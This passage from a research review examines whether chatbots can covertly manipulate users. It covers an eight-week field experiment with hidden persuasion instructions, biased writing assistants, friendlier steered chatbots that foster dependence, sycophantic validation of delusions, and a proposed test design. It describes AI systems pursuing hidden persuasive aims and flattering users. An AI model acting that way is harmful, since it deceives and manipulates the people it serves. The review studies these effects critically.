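The last row comes from the experiment in which AI beat champion debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants telling researchers what they want to hear. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not clearly different from zero. The AI had also succeeded at raising money, but the earlier conversation made no detectable difference when the researchers offered people another chance to donate about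 four and a half months later.

AI can also change people's confidence for weeks, though it may lower confidence more easily than raise it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested on 1,968 people whether GPT-4 could make them more or less sure of their own political views. GPT-4 made them less sure for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them surer. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots that agree with everything a user says. However, Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people surer that they were right in their own quarrels, perhaps because they started with more doubts about those than about their politics.

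One small experiment seems to contradict the general pattern of fading. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then secretly tried to persuade them to change some of their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later it was 6.8. The researchers say the effect strengthened, but the difference between the last two averages could easily be due to chance.

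The design is also a problem because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate something again. Ratings of the comparison scenarios started near the middle, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but the result still needs a larger test.

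### When repetition should add up

If an effect fades slowly enough, the next conversation can build on what is left. Suppose each weekly conversation moves Dana's opinion by d points, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. Immediately after the nth conversation, the total shift is:

d × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = d × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If about 40% of an effect survives a month, r is roughly 0.8 (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If each weekly conversation with a chatbot moved Dana by one point, the fading would leave her 4.2 points from where she started after eight conversations. However long the conversations continued, the total could never exceed 5 points, five times the effect of one conversation.

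This estimate could be too high, because the eighth conversation may add less than the first now that Dana has already heard the arguments. It could also be too low, because the effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If people lost 20% of the effect every week, almost none would remain after ten months, but the follow-up of the AI persuaders found that 14% remained. A small lasting effect from each conversation could keep accumulating for much longer than the formula suggests.

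### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best test of whether covert influence adds up is the main experiment by Velez and colleagues. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a chatbot platform that the researchers had built. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. For four weeks people did small paid tasks, such as planning a trip, so that they would be used to the chatbot before it tried to persuade them. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

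- The covert group (1,422 people) spent eight weeks with a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue against each person's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

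Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. If a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, covert instructions allowed the chatbot to add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted naturally.

| Movement towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
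|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for or against a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

One overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from zero to 0.069 SD, so even its upper limit is only about a fifth of the overt effect.

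### Why the covert chatbot achieved so little

A covert chatbot can act only when its subject comes up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. These changes nearly doubled the share, but the topic still never came up for 40% of the group.

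We can roughly estimate the effect on the people who did meet it by dividing the average effect by their share of the group:

0.034 SD ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on people who never saw basic income mentioned, and that nobody in the comparison groups heard the same arguments from the chatbot. The researchers' own estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068 SD, because they counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who had such a conversation by 51 percentage points.

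On either estimate, the people it reached moved less than a fifth as far as those who had the overt conversation. Failing to reach people reduced the effect by a factor of about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.60), so it explains less than half of the tenfold gap and leaves a factor of about six to explain.

Much of the rest probably comes from how little the chatbot said. In conversations where it raised basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about the subject, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Timing also favoured the overt chat, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks before. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. That is consistent with the effect fading over time, but these people weren't a random sample of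 the group.

Hiding its aim may not have been the main thing that limited the covert basic-income chatbot's effect. The chatbot in the social media pilot also hid its aim but moved opinions five times as far, presumably because the researchers had paid people to discuss the subject. The comparison is rough because the topics and control conditions differed.

There was little sign that the effect grew. In seven weekly surveys, the difference between the covert group and the others was never clearly above zero. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger. Neither result excludes slow growth. The weekly estimates had standard errors of nearly 0.02 SD, so a gradual rise to 0.034 SD would have been hard to see. The researchers had planned another survey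 four weeks after the study ended, but cancelled it because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of it lasted.

Some users noticed the attempt to persuade them. The covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher than the control group did on whether it was trying to persuade them, and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it, but they didn't measurably use it less or trust it less. For a company, moving customers' opinions by a twentieth of a point may still not be worth a slight risk of annoying them.

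### What the field experiment leaves out

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday subjects. They expect covert persuasion to be even less effective on a divisive issue or in a major election. A less cautious company could make it more effective by letting the chatbot argue at greater length or training it specifically to persuade. The participants also knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive information, which may have made some of them wary.

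None of the three groups isolates the effect of personalisation. Existing users of other chatbots could bring a "handoff document" with their preferences and instructions, and the platform used these documents in every group. The side the covert chatbot argued also depended on the person's opinion, but the researchers didn't compare it with a chatbot that argued the same side to everyone. The experiment therefore tests slow, covert influence in general.

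The shortage of openings is also likely to be a much smaller obstacle in personal advice. The researchers cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. In Anthropic's earlier sample, users asked what they should do in their own lives in 6% of conversations. A chatbot with a political aim has to bring up politics itself, but people like Dana already ask about bookkeeping courses, so a chatbot that earns commission on one can argue for it at length without seeming to change the subject.

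### Five days of advice about relationships

A Google DeepMind study focused on personalisation, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Topics included what they valued in other people and where they needed firmer boundaries. The chatbot had three versions, none with a hidden aim: one knew nothing about the user, one received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

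The preregistered results deserve more trust than the others. The researchers committed to testing these outcomes before they ran the study, and they corrected the results for the number of tests. The other results are exploratory and uncorrected, so a few may be significant by chance.

| Outcome | Change over the five days | Effect of personalisation | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | Rose in all groups | None found | Preregistered |
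| Own rating of how intimate the conversations were | Rose in all groups | None found | Preregistered |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Measured only at the end | None found | Preregistered |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | Measured before and after | None found | Preregistered |
| Regret about sharing information | Measured only at the end | None found | Preregistered |
| Finding the chatbot useful | Rose in all groups | None found | Exploratory |
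| Willingness to take its advice | Rose in all groups | Lower at first with memory or a profile | Exploratory |
| Number of personal details shared | Rose in all groups | Rose faster with memory | Exploratory |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | Measured only at the end | Higher with memory | Exploratory |

People noticed the personalisation. Participants with either personalised chatbot rated it as knowing them much better than the control group did, but personalisation changed little else.

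Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people were at first less willing to take personalised advice because a chatbot that already knows things about them can seem intrusive. That could explain the result for the profile version, but it can't explain the result for the memory version, which had nothing to remember on the first day. Both versions had the same extra instructions on how to personalise, which may have made the advice less appealing regardless of what the chatbot knew.

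The results for memory are the most relevant to manipulation, although they are weak. The more personal details people share, the more information a manipulator can use. People shared an average of 3.3 details per session with memory and 3.0 without, a difference that was not quite significant after correction. In the task that tested suggestions, people chose new uses for a household object and believed that their bonus depended partly on choosing plausible ones. They accepted about half a suggestion more on average with memory. Accepting a plausible suggestion is often sensible, and memory didn't make people significantly more likely to accept impossible ones.

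One preregistered outcome did differ between the groups. At the end of the week, people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile were more comfortable than the control group with asking human experts for advice. The researchers wonder whether a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so a less natural replacement for other people.

The increases in closeness and usefulness are hard to interpret. Everyone used a chatbot every day, so there was no comparison group without one. The discussion topics also changed from day to day. The analysis covered only people who completed all five sessions, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out.

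### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer, recruiting 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model more or less inclined to seek a relationship by adding a pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. At one extreme it was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or UK policies, and varied whether the model could remember earlier chats.

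The appeal of the friendlier, relationship-seeking chatbots partly wore off within a month. In the first session, participants rated them 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Over the same month, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the friendlier chatbots. People who had used the friendlier chatbots also ended up about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately friendly versions had the strongest effect, and the most extreme ones put people off.

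Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. They classed 23% of participants as showing this pattern. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one. "Dependence" may be too strong a word, because participants met the definition if their liking fell and their sadness rose by any amount. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good.

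The month of conversations had no measurable benefit for people's emotional or social health, whichever version they used. People who talked about their personal lives ended in slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policies. The difference was 0.06 SD and seems to have arisen because the policy conversations somewhat improved people's emotional health.

Participants who had used the friendlier chatbots also became more inclined to think that AI systems in general really are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A separate study of 1,506 people who used the chatbot in only one session found no clear difference a month later. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the belief changes only with repeated use. But a single session may have had an effect that faded before the follow-up, and they hadn't randomly assigned people to one study or the other.

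Memory again had little effect. Participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory made it no more engaging, likeable or helpful. Memory shifted people's view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points, compared with 14 points for the friendlier personality. Even without memory, people thought the friendlier versions were more personalised. A warm manner may therefore give users much of the feeling of being known, even when the chatbot remembers nothing about them.

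The trial may provide more direct evidence on persuasion, because participants also discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the chatbot each week. The researchers plan to report those results in another paper.

### Is slow manipulation weak, or have researchers tested the wrong cases?

Judging by the field experiment, a company that tells its chatbot to slip occasional political remarks into conversations about other things will probably change few minds. Even if the effect kept growing at the same rate for a year, it would reach only 0.22 SD (0.034 × 52 ÷ 8), less than the effect of the single overt conversation. The fading in the pilot and the flat weekly surveys suggest that it would level off well before then.

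It is much harder to draw conclusions about a minority of vulnerable users. If 2% of people moved by a full SD and nobody else moved at all, the average effect would be 0.02 SD, well within the field experiment's margin of error. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target a 2% minority among its simulated users. All three of the long studies also recruited people willing to sign up for repeated sessions and surveys, who may be quite unlike those who confide in a chatbot at night.

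The studies were also short compared with the years someone might use the same assistant. A chatbot's memory of four earlier conversations about relationships contains much less than a long record of someone's work, money and family. The weak results for memory could therefore mean either that information about the user adds little or that the chatbots didn't yet have enough of it.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a public dataset in which 770 Italians discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. After every conversation, participants reported how far it had changed their opinion. Researchers can use the data to look for changes that build up over time. However, the study had no group without a chatbot, and fewer than a third of the people who registered completed all four weeks, so a trend in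 the reports would not prove that the conversations had caused it.

Most importantly, none of the three long experiments reported whether personal information helped a chatbot pursue a hidden aim. The covert chatbot had a hidden aim but wasn't compared with a version that lacked personal information. The DeepMind chatbots and those in the month-long trial came in versions with and without it, but the published results don't test whether it made hidden aims easier to achieve. So the evidence that slow manipulation is weak applies mainly to brief political remarks, and we should be much less confident that it is weak in sustained personal advice.

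Attachment could also make covert influence easier. In the month-long trial, people who discussed their personal lives relied on the chatbot 7 points more than those who discussed policies after one week, and 10 points more after four. People who rely on a chatbot more will presumably bring it more decisions. That would give a chatbot with a hidden aim the opportunities to influence them that it mostly lacked in the field experiment, even if no single conversation became more persuasive.

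## From changed opinions to changed ways of thinking

If a chatbot convinces Dana that bookkeeping is a good career, it has changed one opinion. The claim that personalised AI can shape how users think also requires a broader change in her thinking. That change could happen in several ways, and researchers would need to measure each differently.

| Target | What might change in Dana | How to measure it |
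|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | She decides that most people who retrain late fail | Ratings of related statements that the chatbot never mentioned |
| Confidence | She is surer than her knowledge justifies | How sure people are, compared with how often they are right |
| Preferences | She wants security more than interesting work | Choices between options when the facts stay the same |
| Attention | She thinks first about what could go wrong | The considerations people list without prompting |
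| Frames and categories | She sorts courses into safe and risky instead of useful and useless | How people group new examples |
| Weighing evidence | One failure counts for more than three successes | Judgements of the same evidence before and after |
| Thinking before asking | She consults the chatbot before forming a view | How long people try alone, and how well they do |

Some of the best evidence on preferences comes from a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. A friendlier manner in the AI left people wanting more AI companionship, but the AI's memory had little effect. The other targets need different kinds of evidence.

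### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Many email programs and word processors now suggest how to finish a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such suggestions could change what writers believe. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model given hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. The researchers chose the side at random rather than tailoring it to the writer.

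People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side it supported, although they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Few people noticed the bias. Of those whose assistant shared their opinion, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed with them.

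When a writer argued strongly against the view GPT-3 was instructed to promote, it tended to continue the writer's argument, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete tool may be more likely to reinforce a writer's initial opinion than to reverse it.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), both described in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those without one. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing and shifted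 less, so information alone can't explain the whole effect.

Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions moved towards the assistant's side. Because this group was self-selected, it may have differed from the control group in other ways. Still, the result suggests that suggestions can influence people who reject them.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance. On each topic, the assistant took the same side for everyone. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift in opinions. About three quarters of participants who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

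Williams-Ceci suggests several explanations for the change in opinions. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall. None of these requires the assistant to know anything about the writer. The experiments measured only short-term changes in beliefs about the topic people wrote on, so they do not yet show whether the effect extends beyond that topic.

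### What writers think about

An assistant could also influence people by changing which ideas occur to them. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions from a larger experiment. The study used assistants with a fixed view of social media, again without tailoring them to individual users.

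When a suggestion appeared, interviewees often stopped developing their own ideas and began deciding whether they agreed with it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Others rejected suggestions but then wrote counterarguments, so they were still writing about a topic the assistant had raised.

The larger dataset fits this account. People had suggestions on screen for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds they spent writing. About 31% of their text came from suggestions they accepted, but they saved only 7.5% of their time, probably because reading and judging suggestions also took time. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

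When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high, and the odds that it appeared in text they wrote themselves were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because autocomplete responds to what someone has already written. A person who has just mentioned addiction, for example, is more likely to get a suggestion about it. The comparison between the positive and critical assistants is more convincing, because writers didn't choose which one they got.

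There is less evidence on frames, and it comes mostly from the interviews. People replaced words and added stories from their own lives but often kept the assistant's underlying point. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently," one said. To show a lasting change in attention or framing, researchers would have to ask these people to write about another subject without the assistant.

### When everyone uses the same assistant

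A different worry is that AI will make people think alike. Bhat and colleagues found that people who wrote with an AI assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote without one. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that AI could homogenise thoughts as well as words. He now writes down his own ideas before asking AI for help.

Bhat and colleagues' result is weak evidence about ordinary assistants, because instructions to argue one side will narrow the topics. But the mechanism is plausible. If people's opinions on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, and one assistant moves everyone a fifth of the way towards its own opinion, the SD falls to 20. Opinions become less varied even though nobody moves very far, and the assistant needs no information about anyone.

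Customised manipulation would instead treat people differently because of what the system knows about them. It might make their opinions more or less varied. A company could use fear to sell a course to Dana and ambition to sell it to someone else, and both would end up wanting the same course. Researchers therefore need to check whether the system's messages depend on who is reading, not just whether people become more alike, to tell the two effects apart.

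The two effects also need different safeguards, because a bias that appears only with anxious users is harder for outsiders to find than one that affects everybody. More personalisation might reduce homogenisation but make customised manipulation easier.

### Accepting answers without checking them

Relying on AI might change people's confidence and how they weigh evidence, as well as their beliefs. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

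In one experiment with 812 people, the researchers also varied whether participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

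With AI available, people became much more confident and much less accurate. In another experiment, the researchers reminded people of the money before every question, and participants answered "I don't know" 8% of the time with AI available, compared with 41% without it. The effect was much the same when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

The AI had no information about the participants, and they had no particular reason to expect it to fail. Someone who finds an answer in a reference book will stop saying "I don't know", which is sensible if the book is usually right. Some stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The researchers also measured people's willingness to admit ignorance only while AI was available, so Dana might be just as willing as before once she closed the chatbot.

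Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They secretly controlled whether a chatbot gave 1,372 people right or wrong answers, and did not tailor this to the individual. Compared with people who had no AI, users were 25 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, and confidence rose even after errors.

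Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Wharton's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) contrasts it with using a calculator, which does one task while the person remains in charge. But surrender can be a reasonable strategy. By the figures above, an AI that was right more than 37.5% of the time would raise average accuracy (0.375 × 25 = 0.625 × 15), if people followed it equally often regardless of how often it was right. The danger is that people accept the wrong answers along with the right ones, which someone could exploit by deliberately inserting a few wrong ones.

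An older experiment comes closer to measuring how people weigh evidence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in 33% of cases when the system disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed. The researchers report that interacting with the system also made people's own judgements more biased. However, the system responded only to the faces, so its answers were not personalised, and judging faces is very different from weighing the reasons for a career change.

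### What remains when the AI is gone

Researchers have to take the AI away to find out whether relying on it changes people's abilities. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some participants practised fractions or reading comprehension with GPT-5, which could give them complete answers, and others practised without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

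| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone without having used AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without having used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstated the effect, because its rules for excluding weak participants removed more people from the control group. The second experiment fixed this, and the difference in problem solving was smaller but still present. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

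This is some of the best evidence that AI affects what people do without it, but the explanation may be ordinary. The control group had more practice, so the AI may have kept people from improving rather than damaged an ability they already had. People also lost a convenient tool just before the test, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the effect lasted for hours or days. The chatbot wasn't personalised and was meant only to help.

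How people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were more motivated, although the groups had similar scores before using AI.

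AI can also support reasoning if developers design it to. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and others in which high school students practised maths with GPT-4. Students did worse once they no longer had it, but a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes research on people learning a new programming language. Those who asked AI for explanations understood the material better than those who had it write the code.

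These results show that good design can protect learning, but not that AI makes people better at reasoning on their own. Still, accuracy rose substantially in the puzzle experiments when the AI was right, and Wharton reports that rewards and immediate feedback made people much more likely to reject its wrong answers. A chatbot could plausibly help Dana think by asking her to list her reasons before it replied, using the same memory that another chatbot might use to frighten her.

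### Chatbots and delusions

The most extreme changes in thinking attributed to chatbots are delusions. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. Delusions therefore involve how a person weighs evidence as well as what they believe.

*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes reports of chatbots that appear to amplify psychotic thinking by validating beliefs about persecution or special importance. In a case report cited by the Centre for Future Generations, a woman with no psychiatric history came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which had repeatedly validated the idea.

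Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose an "amplification spiral", in which the chatbot mirrors the user's language, generates material that fits their story, and agrees with them without checking whether the story is true. Personalisation is central to this account, which is still a hypothesis. The philosopher Lucy Osler has argued that people can "hallucinate with AI", as well as being misled by an AI's own errors. On this view, the false belief develops between the person and the system, even if neither started with all of it.

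There is little experimental evidence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of which were conceptual. The seventh, by Yeung and others, tested chatbots on simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees, and did so more readily when users only hinted at them. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how such replies affect real people.

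Case reports can't settle this, because some users would have become delusional anyway. If, for illustration, one adult in 5,000 developed psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, a chatbot with a billion adult users would have 200,000 new cases among them annually. Many of these people would presumably discuss their delusions with it. According to the scoping review, people in the early stages of psychosis often looked up their experiences on search engines, which chatbots can now replace. A chatbot's agreement could still make an illness start sooner, last longer or become more dangerous, but measuring that would require comparing similar people whose chatbots responded differently.

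### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Anthropic researchers and two outside co-authors, looked for a broader range of harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count. For example, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

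Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as users saying they regretted following Claude's advice. The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

| What might be distorted | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
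| Beliefs | Claude confirms that a user is under surveillance | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a partner toxic and tells the user to leave | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | Claude writes messages that the user sends unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The researchers also checked conversations with moderate potential, so the last column isn't a subset of the severe cases. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% for software development.

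If severe distortions of belief were spread evenly across users, someone who had ten conversations a week would encounter one about every two and a half years, but they are probably concentrated among far fewer people. Rates were higher among users who seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it. This could be because Claude harmed vulnerable people, or because people already in crisis had more troubling conversations.

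The rates are approximate. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which leaves plenty of room for error. The researchers could also miss harm that users didn't recognise or never mentioned, so finding no distorted value judgements is only weak evidence that there were none.

In some conversations, users who had sent messages drafted by Claude said "it wasn't me" or wished they had trusted their intuition. These are unusually direct signs that people had acted against their own judgement. But the study had no control group, examined each conversation separately, and didn't measure whether Claude's memory of a user made such cases more likely.

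### Does this amount to customised manipulation?

The writing and reasoning experiments show that AI can influence people's thinking without being tailored to them, but it doesn't follow that tailoring would make the influence stronger. A personalised writing assistant might suggest arguments that Dana would find especially natural to adopt, or it might just repeat what she already thinks.

In the reported delusions, chatbots responded closely to each user's story, but there is no sign that anyone wanted the user to become delusional. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. It lacks the deliberate targeting in Susser and colleagues' account, but it might be careless influence in Klenk's sense if the system produced whatever kept the user engaged.

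Anthropic says the users in its study "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and scripts and usually accept them. This fairly describes someone who wants Claude to write a message. It is less convincing for someone who asks "am I wrong?", since that person has asked for a judgement and may get only agreement. People who ask for advice can still be manipulated, and Irving could manipulate Tonya just as well if she had come to him for it.

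Broad changes in thinking could also make people easier to manipulate without tailoring. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants with a helpful record persuaded people to choose a false answer in 96% of trials, compared with 71% for assistants with a mixed record. The experiment was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it makes sense that people check a reliable adviser less. If Dana had stopped checking her chatbot's advice, a company that earned commission on a course might only need the chatbot to recommend it, and would have less reason to exploit her fear of failing.

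## What experiments would test the claim

None of the experiments described so far tests the whole claim. Shen and colleagues varied both the hidden aim and the user profile, but only in single conversations. The longer studies, including the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, did not report whether a profile made a hidden aim more effective. A better test would vary both the aim and the profile, run for months, and measure how people reason as well as what they think.

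Researchers could offer people a free chatbot for everyday decisions, such as what to buy, which course to take or how to spend a weekend. For half of the participants, the chatbot would only try to help. For the rest, it would have a hidden aim, assigned at random, of making the person either more cautious or bolder. The cautious version would emphasise what could go wrong, and the bold version what could go right. Participants would already be asking about decisions, so the chatbot wouldn't have to wait for a relevant topic to come up, as the basic-income chatbot did.

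The coin toss solves two problems with earlier experiments: ratings that start high have little room to rise, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle. If the chatbot pushes half of the people in each direction, neither problem can make the chatbot look more or less successful on average.

The researchers also randomly decide whether the chatbot uses the participant's own profile, another participant's profile or no profile, which makes six groups in total.

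| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No profile: hidden aim against no aim | The effect of covert steering that ignores who the user is |
| Hidden aim: own profile against no profile | Everything personalisation adds, including the impression of being known |
| Hidden aim: own profile against another person's | What correct information about the user adds |
| Hidden aim: another person's profile against no profile | The effect of seeming personal, less the cost of getting things wrong |
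| No aim: own profile against no profile | What personalisation does when the chatbot is only trying to help |

The most important comparison for testing customisation is between a chatbot given the user's own profile and one given another person's. If Dana's chatbot sways her just as well using notes about a confident accountant, its success can't depend on knowing that she fears failure. Both chatbots also get the same instructions, whereas in the five-day study of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues, the instructions to personalise may themselves have put people off.

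However, a wrong profile can make a chatbot's replies less effective. A chatbot that treats a plumber as a nurse will seem broken, and in one of the donation experiments by Caffier and colleagues, appeals written for a very different reader raised less money than the others. The researchers should therefore take the substitute profile from someone of similar age and occupation. They could also have one model read the profile and pick an approach from a list, and a second model write the reply without seeing the profile. This would keep one participant's personal details out of another's conversation. It would also prevent the chatbot from mentioning the participant's own details, so the experiment might underestimate what a real product could do.

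For a fair comparison, the chatbot without a profile also needs to be as persuasive as the researchers can make it.

### Measuring how people reason

Every month, participants would complete tasks on a website without the chatbot, about subjects they had never discussed with it, such as a stranger's job offer or a plan to close a street to cars. They would list the considerations that came to mind, judge how much each piece of evidence should count, and answer factual questions and say how sure they were of each answer. Raters who didn't know which group a person was in would score the lists.

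If people with the cautious chatbot began to list more risks of closing the street, the chatbot would have changed how they thought about decisions they hadn't discussed with it. The researchers could also measure how long people worked on a problem before asking for help.

To test whether the chatbot bypassed people's judgement, the researchers could use the earlier idea of having it recommend the better of two options to half of the participants and the worse one to the rest. The options could be two offers for the same product at slightly different prices, and the researchers would refund the difference afterwards.

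### Deciding in advance what would count

Researchers can explain almost any result after seeing it, so they should publish their criteria for judging the claim before running an experiment. The table suggests criteria for each of the claim's five parts.

| Part of the claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the person | The approach the system ranks first for someone beats its second choice, by more than when it ranks them using another person's profile | The person's own profile improves the ranking no more than another person's |
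| Gain from tailoring | A hidden aim has more effect with the person's own profile than with another person's or none | The data rule out a gain of 0.05 SD or more over the chatbot without a profile |
| Getting round judgement | People take the recommended offer about as often when it is the worse one, and many reverse their choice after learning of the aim | People mostly reject the worse offer, and stand by their choices |
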